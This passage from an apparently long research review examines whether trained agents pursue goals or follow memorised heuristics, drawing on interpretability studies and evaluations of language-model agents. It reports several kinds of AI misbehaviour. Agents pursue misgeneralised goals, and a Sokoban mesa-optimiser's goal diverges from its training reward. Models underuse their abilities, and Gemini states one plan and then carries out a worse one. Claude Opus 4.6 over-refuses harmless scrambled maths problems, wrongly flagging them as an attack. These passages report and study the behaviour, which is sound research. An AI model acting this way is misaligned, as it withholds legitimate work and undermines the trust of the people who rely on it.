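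In 87.71% of clear cases, the full model correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often. Excluding runs in which the agent reached neither object lowered this to 79.03%. On the first measure, a version that used only the most recent goal scored 77.28%. A version that used both goals but not their order scored 87.10%, almost as high as the full model, so the order seems to matter much less than which goals the agent has had. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one training stage, its error on agents with two stages was still about half the error from assuming all outcomes were equally likely.

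They trained each agent only once, with one network type and one training method. They argue that the many similar training histories make up for the lack of repeats. That is reasonable for the averages, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results are a reason not to rely on the prediction for any individual agent.

### A goal or an attraction to features

A model that just adds up colours and shapes predicts these agents' choices well, so they may have no goal beyond being drawn to certain visual features. Brown and Young measured each model's error by how far its predicted probabilities were from the observed ones. Assuming all outcomes were equally likely gave an error of 0.368. Fitting a separate value for each object to each agent's choices reduced the error to 0.092, while fitting values only for colours and shapes reduced it to 0.125. The colour and shape values therefore achieve about 88%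 of the improvement that the object values do. Some of the remaining 12% may be noise, because the model with object values has more than twice as many adjustable parameters.

Simple attraction produces consistent choices, so consistent choices can't rule it out. If an agent gives red a value of 1 and crosses a value of 2, it will rank objects consistently whether or not it represents any of them as something to reach.

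How an agent gets to an object is better evidence of goal pursuit. An agent that reflexively steps towards the nearest red patch will stall at the first wall in its way. Langosco and colleagues' mazes have only one path between any two squares, so a mouse often has to move away from the corner to reach it, and it manages this in mazes it has never seen. By this report's definition, the mouse is pursuing a goal, even if the goal is only a place on the screen. Brown and Young's mazes are more open, with walls on about a fifth of the squares, so reaching an object there is weaker evidence.

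By contrast, the agent that chased the keys in its own inventory appears to have been attracted to pictures of keys. An agent that wanted to have keys would have had no reason to chase those, because it already had them. The CoinRun agent is harder to classify. Its tendency to move right could reflect a goal of getting further along the level or merely a habit of pressing one button. It gets round obstacles in new levels, which is evidence for the goal, but the levels nearly always reward pressing right, so a habit combined with good reactions to obstacles might look much the same. A level in which the only way forward begins with a long detour to the left would help to distinguish the two.

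Describing an agent as having a single goal may also be too simple. When the mouse trained on cheese in the corner has to choose between the corner and the cheese, it often goes to the corner, especially if the cheese is not nearby, but sometimes it goes to the cheese. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* reports that its authors expected to find a corner goal and a cheese goal, and at first dismissed as exceptions the mazes that didn't fit. They later decided this was a mistake and that the agent's goals were richer than any combination of those two.

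## Looking inside trained networks for goals and plans

The mouse's choice of corner or cheese doesn't reveal what its network computes between seeing the maze and moving. Researchers can examine this computation directly, because they can read and change every number in a trained network, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean.

### Reading activations and changing them

A network processes its input in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's activations into new ones. Researchers study these activations in two main ways. They train probes to read some quantity from them, such as the position of the cheese, or they intervene by changing some activations while the network runs to see how its output changes.

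A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Suppose the parcel robot's camera shows the door of the accounts department. The early layers will probably contain the door's position because the image does, so a probe may read it even if the robot is replaying a stored route. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself. Researchers therefore compare their probes with others trained on the raw input or on a network with random weights. If the probe does much better on the trained network, training has made the information easier to read, though the network may still not use it.

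Interventions can show whether it does. There are three common kinds:

- *Ablation* sets some activations to zero to see what the network can no longer do.
- *Patching* replaces some activations with those the network produced for a different input.
- *Steering* adds chosen numbers to the activations to push behaviour in a particular direction.

If changing the activations that encode the door's position sends the robot somewhere else, this is evidence that the robot uses that information. But the change may have only damaged the network, so experimenters also need to show that similar changes elsewhere in the network have less effect, or that the change produces the specific behaviour they predicted. Interventions like this can also provide evidence about whether an agent plans with the world model its policy encodes, which Richens and colleagues' theorems leave open.

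### Atari policies reduced to state machines

If a network has only stored a sequence of moves, researchers should be able to replace it with something much simpler. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) tried this in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. They studied recurrent networks, which keep a memory by carrying numbers from one time step to the next. They turned each network into a *finite-state machine*, which has a limited number of memory states, an action for each state, and a table that gives the next state for each observation.

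1. Train a recurrent network to play the game. Run it, with some random actions for variety, and record its memory and the features it extracts from each screen.
2. Train two more networks, one on the memories and one on the features. Each squeezes its input through a few units that can only take the values −1, 0 and 1, then reconstructs the input as well as it can.
3. Insert these into the original network, so that everything it remembers or sees has to pass through the coarse codes. If its score drops, train it to imitate the original.
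4. Let it play, and list the codes that occur. Each memory code becomes a state and each screen code an observation. Record which state follows each combination.
5. Use a standard algorithm to merge states and observations wherever this leaves the machine's behaviour unchanged.

The coarse codes could in principle produce an enormous machine. With 64 units there are about 3 × 10³⁰ possible memory codes, but in one Bowling machine only 49 occurred, and merging reduced these to 33. Koul and colleagues also tried the method on three artificial tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine, and it found that machine in 11 of 12 attempts. These are the results for six Atari games, using the same code sizes throughout:

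| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 4 | 12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,335 | 8 | 29 |

The machines for Freeway and Bowling have only one observation, so they are open-loop: nothing on the screen can affect what they do, although the original networks received a new image at every step. The Freeway machine always moves up. The Bowling machine plays an opening sequence and then repeats a loop, which Koul and colleagues say is hard to notice by watching it play. The machines for Breakout and Space Invaders score much lower than the original networks, so they are a less reliable guide to those networks.

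Pong seemed to be the opposite case. The next state of its machine depends only on the current screen, so the policy appeared to react to each screen without using memory.

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) instead thought that merging states hid how the machines worked, because it combined moments of the game that had little in common. They kept the full machine and collapsed each stretch with only one way forward into a single arrow. This left the *decision points*, the states from which the machine's path depends on the screen.

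They then tested whether the decisions mattered by removing one branch at a time, sending the machine down the most frequently used branch instead, and keeping the change if the score did not fall. In all seven deterministic Atari games they tried, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score, including all 102 in one Space Invaders machine.

In Pong, Danesh and colleagues found a decision point at the start of each round, where the machine entered one of three loops. The choice depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, and one of the loops was enough to win every time. The researchers compare this to a driver who picks between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is odd or even.

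A Pong policy can fit both the reactive and the open-loop descriptions because the game is deterministic. If each moment has its own screen, a rule that maps screens to moves and a rule that maps times to moves produce the same play. Sticky actions would distinguish the two rules by making the same screen appear at a different time.

Pruning is therefore weaker evidence of memorisation than it first appears. A program that planned every move would also play the same deterministic game the same way each time, and a recording of its moves would get the same score. One of the Boxing machines had no decision points even before pruning, with 1,274 states and 1,270 observations, so it was practically a transcript of one game, which doesn't show what the network would have done if someone had moved its opponent. The single-observation machines for Freeway and Bowling are better evidence of memorisation,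 because their code for the screen stayed the same while the picture changed.

The method doesn't make every policy look open-loop. Danesh and colleagues also applied it to three control tasks with some randomness. In CartPole, where the agent must balance a pole on a moving cart, two decision points remained, and both depended sensibly on the pole's motion. In Lunar Lander, more than 180 remained. In randomised Atari games, the machines consisted mostly of many separate sequences. Danesh and colleagues suggest that either their method is inadequate there or the networks store many sequences and follow whichever best matches what they observe. Such networks would resemble the lookup table that He and colleagues built for a robot.

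### What a goal would look like inside a network

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a blog post by Mark Xu, proposes criteria for recognising a goal from a system's internal workings. Roughly, an agent is *mechanistically* goal-directed if one can separate it into a goal and an optimisation process that pursues the goal. Xu lists four properties:

- The part of the system that holds the goal is fairly compact.
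- Describing the system in this way helps to predict its internal structure.
- The optimisation process can achieve the goal in a broad range of environments.
- The more efficiently the system pursues its goal, the more goal-directed it is.

A short-sighted agent and a far-sighted one may differ internally only in a single number that sets how much later rewards count, so looking far ahead isn't on the list.

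Xu conjectures that agents that behave as if they have goals will usually have this kind of mechanism too, at least if the goals are complicated and the environments diverse. The conjecture could fail if heuristics can store enough of the results of optimisation in advance. For example, Xu suggests that a maze-solver that searches for a route could behave identically to one that uses good heuristics.

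A commenter replied that the two would behave differently in some mazes, though perhaps not in those used for training and testing. This seems right, and it is a good reason to look inside the network, since knowing the mechanism could help predict behaviour in untried mazes.

### Editing the location of the cheese

*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* examines a mouse that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 region of the maze. Its network has 3.5 million weights. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called *channels*, each laid out like a map of the maze. The researchers inspected the channels and found 11 with high activations where the cheese was.

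They tested these channels by patching in activations from other mazes and checking whether this changed the mouse's most likely move at the junction where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The move changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through information about the cheese's location, though they also seem to carry some other information.

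The researchers then edited a channel by hand. Changing just one of the 32,768 activations at that layer often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze, even past the real cheese. They could not send the mouse everywhere, and they found it harder to redirect it to places further from its usual path to the top right.

They measured this with a kind of average of the probabilities that the mouse would make each move on the direct path to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

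These edits may have changed what the network perceives rather than what it pursues. In the animal experiments, the equivalent of putting a high activation in a new place would be moving the food, not making it unattractive. In another experiment, which came closer to devaluation, the researchers calculated how the activations changed when cheese was added to a maze, then subtracted that difference as the mouse ran. The mouse became much less likely to go to the cheese, but it often behaved as if it couldn't see any.

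So the network has a compact, editable record of where one of its targets is. Xu's criteria would require a separate part that makes the mouse seek the cheese, and these experiments did not isolate one. The mouse also does not behave like an efficient planner. It was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for path length.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

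Better evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that learned the game without a built-in world model. They required a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts.

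To look for plans, the researchers trained probes to predict whether a box would later be pushed off a given square, and in which direction. Other probes predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from where. Each probe could read only the 32 activations at that square in one layer, yet these probes did far better than probes given the picture of the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, as one would expect if the agent was still planning.

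The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is less direct. It comes mostly from examples in which the network starts to form an obvious route, then replaces it with a longer one that avoids an obstacle.

Bush and colleagues tested influence more rigorously, using levels they built with a short route and a long one. They used the probes to find which changes in the activations represented "never" and each direction, then applied the change for "never" along the short route and the change for a direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of similar size using untrained probes.

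| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route: trained probe | Untrained probe | Box takes the long route: trained probe | Untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how a network of the same design builds its plans. They found that individual channels store the plan directly. For example, one channel is active on squares from which a box will be pushed right. Of the 96 channels they examined, 59 represented paths. Erasing the state these channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing it in the other 37 cut the share by 10.5%. Erasing it in a random 37 of the path channels still cut the share by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due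 to the number of channels.

The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

1. Weights that respond to boxes and targets activate the first squares of possible paths.
2. Other weights extend each path square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour going straight on over turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it.
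4. Where two paths compete for the same box, the more active one suppresses the other.

The weights in step 2 contain part of a world model, since they encode which square a box reaches when the agent pushes it in each direction. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to improve the network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. When they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level. Stored solutions to the training levels are very unlikely to explain this result.

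Their results also show that a probe can pick up information the network doesn't use. When they tried to change the agent's next action by editing its planned movements, they succeeded 53.2% of the time using the channels they had identified, but only 20.7% of the time using a probe. They think the probes had partly relied on channels that were only correlated with the plan. The gap was small for planned box movements, with success rates of 86.3% using the channels and 82.5% using a probe.

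Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that uses internal reasoning to pursue a goal. They argue that its goal differs slightly from the training reward, which deducted 0.1 for every step. The path channels don't record length, and the network tends to choose short paths because those are the first to connect a box to a target.

Of the networks in this section, this one comes closest to meeting Xu's criteria. The parts that respond to targets serve as something like a goal, and the path-extending weights search for a way to reach it. Its planning is specialised, though, because the channels match the game's grid square for square. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar mechanisms in four other networks of the same design, and Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different design and another game. Bush and colleagues left open whether a general-purpose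 network would learn to plan in a less convenient environment. Arghal and colleagues have since probed a language model that navigates a grid, though.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and studied the network that proposes moves. This network has 15 layers and a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a smaller version did not. The solution to each begins with a move, the opponent's reply and a follow-up move.

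If the network looks ahead, information about the follow-up move should affect its choice of first move. To test this, Jenner and colleagues altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that greatly changed the network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into a run on the original.

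Patching the square where the follow-up move would end had an unusually large effect. In one layer, it reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares that were neither changed nor the destination of the player's first or follow-up move, the largest effect averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

They also found a component that often carries information from the follow-up move's destination back to the first move's. Setting a single number in it to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe predicted the follow-up move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

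Jenner and colleagues chose difficult positions that the network solved, so the results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. They also tested only one line of play per position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers alternative lines. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made it switch to another. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though a probe could predict that move only weakly.

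The look-ahead component that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and much less in other positions. The network's look-ahead therefore seems more like a set of specialised mechanisms than one general search.

Even when the look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which stopping at an earlier layer would have given the correct move but the final output did not. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, the look-ahead seemed to work normally.

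The correct moves were mostly checks and captures, often involving a sacrifice, but in 68.3% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the look-ahead. When they steered the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000, the same change led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and to fail 129 it had previously solved.

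The reward didn't cause these failures. Training teaches the network to imitate the results of an explicit search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles the network had failed, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. The preference for safety probably suits ordinary games better than these puzzles. The last layer does help overall. In a tournament between versions of the network, the full one was rated 2,268 and the version that stopped one layer earlier was rated 1,670.

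Someone who had found only the look-ahead would therefore have predicted the wrong move in thousands of puzzles. This fits MacDermott's doubt that a whole system sits at one point on the scale between planning and memory, since planning and heuristics here can favour different moves in the same position.

### Collections of narrow rules

Some networks succeed at tasks that have a simple general solution, apparently without using it. Othello-GPT is an eight-layer network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves so far. It never receives a picture of the board, but a simple probe can read the board from its activations almost perfectly. The probe has to classify each square as the current player's, the opponent's or empty, rather than as black, white or empty. Editing this board information in the activations changes the moves the network predicts, so the network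 uses it.

Othello-GPT seems to keep track of the board by combining many independent rules, each for a small part of it, whereas a programmer would apply one rule for flipping discs everywhere. The network may also contain a compact algorithm, since the evidence for the separate rules doesn't exclude one. Separate rules may be a reasonable solution for this kind of network, which has no efficient way to apply one rule at every position. The case shows that a network can have a world model and compute it with heuristics.

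*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports something similar in language models doing sums. One neuron it examines is associated with results between 4 and 6 and with the digit pattern 005, and it promotes the number 5 most strongly. Combining rules like this can give a precise answer. For 47 + 36, a rule that favours answers in the eighties and another that favours answers ending in 3 would together pick out 83, though neither performs addition.

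Both rules apply to many sums, so this isn't memorisation of individual ones. But a collection of such rules may have gaps, and a few correct answers to new sums wouldn't reveal where they are.

### From stored sums to a general method

Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to do modular addition and followed the change inside it from stored answers to a general algorithm. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. If the clock has 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, then 100 + 20 = 7. They trained the network on about 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible sums.

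The network soon got its training sums right but failed on the others, as a lookup table would. After much more training, it suddenly became good at the others too, a pattern called *grokking*. By then it was using a general method:

1. It represents each number a as a point on a circle, at the angle 2πka/113, for a few different whole numbers k.
2. It combines the points for a and b to get the angle for a + b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Going past a full turn has the same effect as subtracting 113.
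3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct.
4. It adds up the scores for the different values of k.

Several values of k are useful because a single value may not clearly separate the correct answer from the rest. The number next to the correct answer scores 0.998 with k = 1, but −0.37 with k = 35.

Because the researchers knew the method, they could measure it separately from the stored answers. At each stage of training, they tested the network with only the parts of its calculation that used the important values of k. They also tested it on its training sums with those parts removed. The network memorised its training sums first. The circular method then developed gradually, while performance on new sums barely improved. The sudden improvement on new sums came later, as the network lost its stored answers. Training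 included a penalty on large weights, which favours a compact method over thousands of separate answers.

This much detail is possible partly because the network is tiny and its task has an exact mathematical description. The network also has no outcome to pursue, so learning the method did not give it a goal. But for a long stretch of training, it contained both stored answers and a growing general method, and its scores on new sums barely reflected the method's growth.

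## Tests of language model agents

Researchers who test CoinRun agents know what the agents encountered in training. Nobody fully knows this for a large language model, because it has learned from an enormous amount of text and its developer may not disclose all the sources. A puzzle that seems new to the experimenter may come from a web page in the training data. This makes it hard to meet Gillen's requirement that observers know an agent's history.

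A language model usually receives its goal in the *prompt*, the text it responds to. This makes the goal easy to change, but tests that use prompted goals show how the model pursues goals that people give it, and may reveal nothing about any goals it acquired in training. Failure is also hard to interpret, because a model that gets lost in a maze may be pursuing the exit badly or not pursuing it at all.

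### Finding the way through a text grid

Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural tests with probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in text before it answers. In the prompt, they gave the model a map of a grid, with symbols for the walls, the goal and the model's position, and told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model then chose one move at a time.

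The agent's moves were optimal 97% of the time in 7-by-7 grids and 79% of the time in 15-by-15 grids. All its moves were optimal in grids without obstacles, but a third were wrong in mazes with no loops.

The researchers then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, swapped their rows and columns, or exchanged the start and the goal. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes made a significant difference. This counts against a fixed bias, such as the CoinRun agent's tendency to move right. It is weaker evidence against memorised routes, because the original grids were randomly generated and were probably also new to the model. The model's success in finding its way through so many random grids is better evidence against memorised routes.

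Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, it reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the useless key in 17%. In that setting, 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When a grid had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67% of the time.

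Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may have contributed, since it explained at length how keys open doors. Either way, a heuristic about keys seems to have interfered at times with the model's pursuit of the goal without replacing it.

### What the probes recovered

The researchers recorded the model's activations just before it began to reason and just after it finished. One probe predicted what a square contained from these activations and the square's coordinates. A small neural network classified about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe on grids of that size. In the decoded maps, the network labelled the goal's square correctly in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on grid size, but often gave neighbouring squares the same label. Its predicted position for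 the goal or the model was less than two squares off on average, even in the largest grids.

Other probes estimated the distance to the goal and predicted the model's next ten moves all at once.

| What the probe had to recover | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Distance to the goal | 3.2 steps off on average | 2.7 steps off on average |
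| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| Next five moves, all correct | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that reasoning shifts what the model's activations represent, from a broad picture of the grid and a longer plan towards the next move. The evidence for the longer plan is modest. They compare the 7.3% with random guessing, which would get five moves right 0.1% of the time, but routes often continue in a straight line. If each move repeated the previous one 60% of the time, guessing one random direction for all five moves would be right 3% of the time.

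They also checked the model's mistakes against the decoded map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been optimal on that map, so some failures may come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a missing goal. But some wrong moves would also be optimal on an unrelated map by chance, since one or two of the four moves are usually best. Overall, more of the model's moves were optimal in the real grid (87%) than on the decoded map (83%), so the probe evidently missed some of the information the model was using.

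Finally, the researchers patched in activations from a grid in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but patching every layer did. Replacing everything the network has computed about the map is close to giving it a different map, so we learn little from this about how the model uses the information. Arghal and colleagues consider their findings consistent with a goal-directed agent, but acknowledge that they have not established a causal link between the decoded representations and behaviour.

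By this report's definition, the model was pursuing the goal in its prompt, because it adapted to new starts, goals and obstacles. The experiments did not test whether it would stop if the goal lost its value. One easy test would be to add a sentence to the prompt saying that the goal square is now dangerous.

The model did much worse when Arghal and colleagues hid distant squares until it came near them. It walked into walls, retraced its steps needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, also retraced its steps needlessly and headed for known dead ends. The researchers suspect that neither model had trained on similar problems. They left these grids out of the main study because they could not tell whether the failures came from weak ability or a missing goal.

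### Performance compared with ability

Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and colleagues propose a way to separate the two in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They measure a model's abilities on small tasks, work out how well it would do on a larger task if it used them fully, and compare this with how well it actually does:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score).

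A model that fully uses its capabilities scores 1, even if they are limited, and a model that does no better than chance scores 0. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, by contrast, gives a system with limited capabilities a low score even if it uses them fully.

The models worked with three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading contained a random error, typically about 10% of the height. In one task, they had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 9 cm high. The possible towers are then 14, 15 and 17 cm high, so choosing at random gives 15.33 cm on average. With invented results for the model, the calculation goes like this:

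1. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers record its errors.
2. A program adds errors from this record to the true heights and picks the two blocks that now seem tallest. It repeats this thousands of times. Say it gets the 17 cm tower 90% of the time and the 15 cm tower 10% of the time, an average of 16.8 cm.
3. In the actual task, the model's towers average 16.3 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.3 − 15.33) / (16.8 − 15.33) = 0.66.

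A second model might estimate heights so poorly that its towers would average only 16 cm even if it made full use of its abilities. If its towers do average 16 cm, it scores 1, though they are shorter than the first model's.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025, and most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once and built a poor tower. The Gemini models generally did better when the experimenters led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, so longer prompts did not explain most of the shortfall.

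The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. The order was also similar when they were ranked by how many measurements they took or how persistently they rebuilt a fallen tower. This is some evidence that the score reflects a stable property of a model, though all the tasks involved blocks.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well below what its abilities allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse. The second prompt resembles devaluation, but it may have worked only as permission to do less.

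Everitt and colleagues point out that a low score can have other causes. Developers may have trained a model to be brief or to finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. The score also measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, not goals from training or how approved conduct carries over to new cases. A high score doesn't rule out memorisation, because a model could carry out every step by a stored procedure and still use its abilities fully.

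### Changing familiar problems

A simple way to detect a remembered answer is to change one number in a familiar question. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses this test on school mathematics problems. A model that relies on memory may repeat the old answer instead of working out the new one.

A wrong answer to the changed question could also mean that the model can't solve it. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses a comparison that separates these explanations. It takes 97 well-known puzzles and changes a few words or numbers to make each one trivial. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

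They can't, because each meeting changes the difference between any two colours by 0 or 3. For all of them to become maroon, the numbers of purple and yellow would both have to reach 0, but their difference starts at 2 and so can never become 0. The same argument rules out the other two colours. In the easy version there are 15 purple chameleons, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon.

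The models did well on the original puzzles but often failed the easy versions, sometimes by repeating steps from the original solution. For 64 of the puzzles, the researchers also wrote a version that kept the easy logic but changed the setting, for example to football fans who change teams. Every model did better on these than on the easy versions that resembled the originals. Weak reasoning ability can't explain the difference, since both versions required the same reasoning. The models included several that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

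In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in newer models. In one of their 30 riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 84.9% of the original riddles right but 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred people showed the opposite pattern, getting 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones right.

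The altered riddles still include the question of how the events are possible, which invites the reader to look for a trick, so a model could fail them without remembering the originals. Fascendini and colleagues got better evidence of memory by showing each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better the models remembered a riddle, the more likely they were to solve it, and the less likely they were to solve its altered version. But the models ran without extended reasoning and were asked for a one-sentence explanation, so the results show what they do when they answer quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the least accuracy on the altered riddles, while Claude Opus 4.6 was among the models that lost the most.

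*MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic instead, much as Shah reversed the winning condition in noughts and crosses. Qwen2.5 32B partly adapted when it saw examples of the new rules, but still gave the ordinary answer more often than expected by chance. Smaller models gave the ordinary answer even more often.

Some altered problems do not test recall. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambled competition mathematics problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the word order or writing the text in zigzags, and told the models how to unscramble them. Averaged over these changes, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by up to 54% for open models. The correct answers stayed the same, so a model that unscrambled a problem and remembered its answer would still have passed. The test mainly shows how much a model depends on the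 usual format. Accuracy fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled text, perhaps because its safety filters wrongly flagged it as an attack. The score alone does not distinguish these refusals from mathematical errors.

### Proofs of open problems

The developers of these models have since released stronger ones, and some results from 2026 cannot be recall of a stored solution. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). This conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers had been open since 1859, so the model had no solution to remember. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib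 communities certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). A month earlier, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science (discussed in Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026).

A model may well construct such a proof from techniques it remembers, as human mathematicians do. This would fit MacDermott's suggestion that very capable systems combine many remembered pieces. But combining them into a new, correct proof requires general ability. The same kind of model may still give the remembered answer to a familiar riddle after the riddle has been altered, so that failure is poor evidence that it can't reason.

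A system that aims to find the truth, one that aims to satisfy the proof checker and one that aims to please its user could all produce the same proof, so the proofs do not show which goals a model has.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If a model had a wrong goal, one might expect its errors to be consistent. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this consistency by asking models the same questions at least 30 times. They divide a model's error into *bias*, which remains when its answers are averaged, and *variance*, which comes from answers differing between runs. They call the share due to variance *incoherence*.

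One version of their calculation represents an answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The error is the squared distance between this list and the correct one. The table applies this to one question with four options, where A is correct.

| Answers over many runs | Error | Due to bias | Due to variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
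| Each option equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A 70% of the time, otherwise B | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.7 |
| A 70% of the time, otherwise B, C or D equally often | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.8 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. When the researchers split the answers to each science question by length of reasoning, those with longer reasoning were more incoherent, though about as accurate, so the pattern was not only due to hard questions taking longer.

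On easy questions, the larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than those of the smaller models. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

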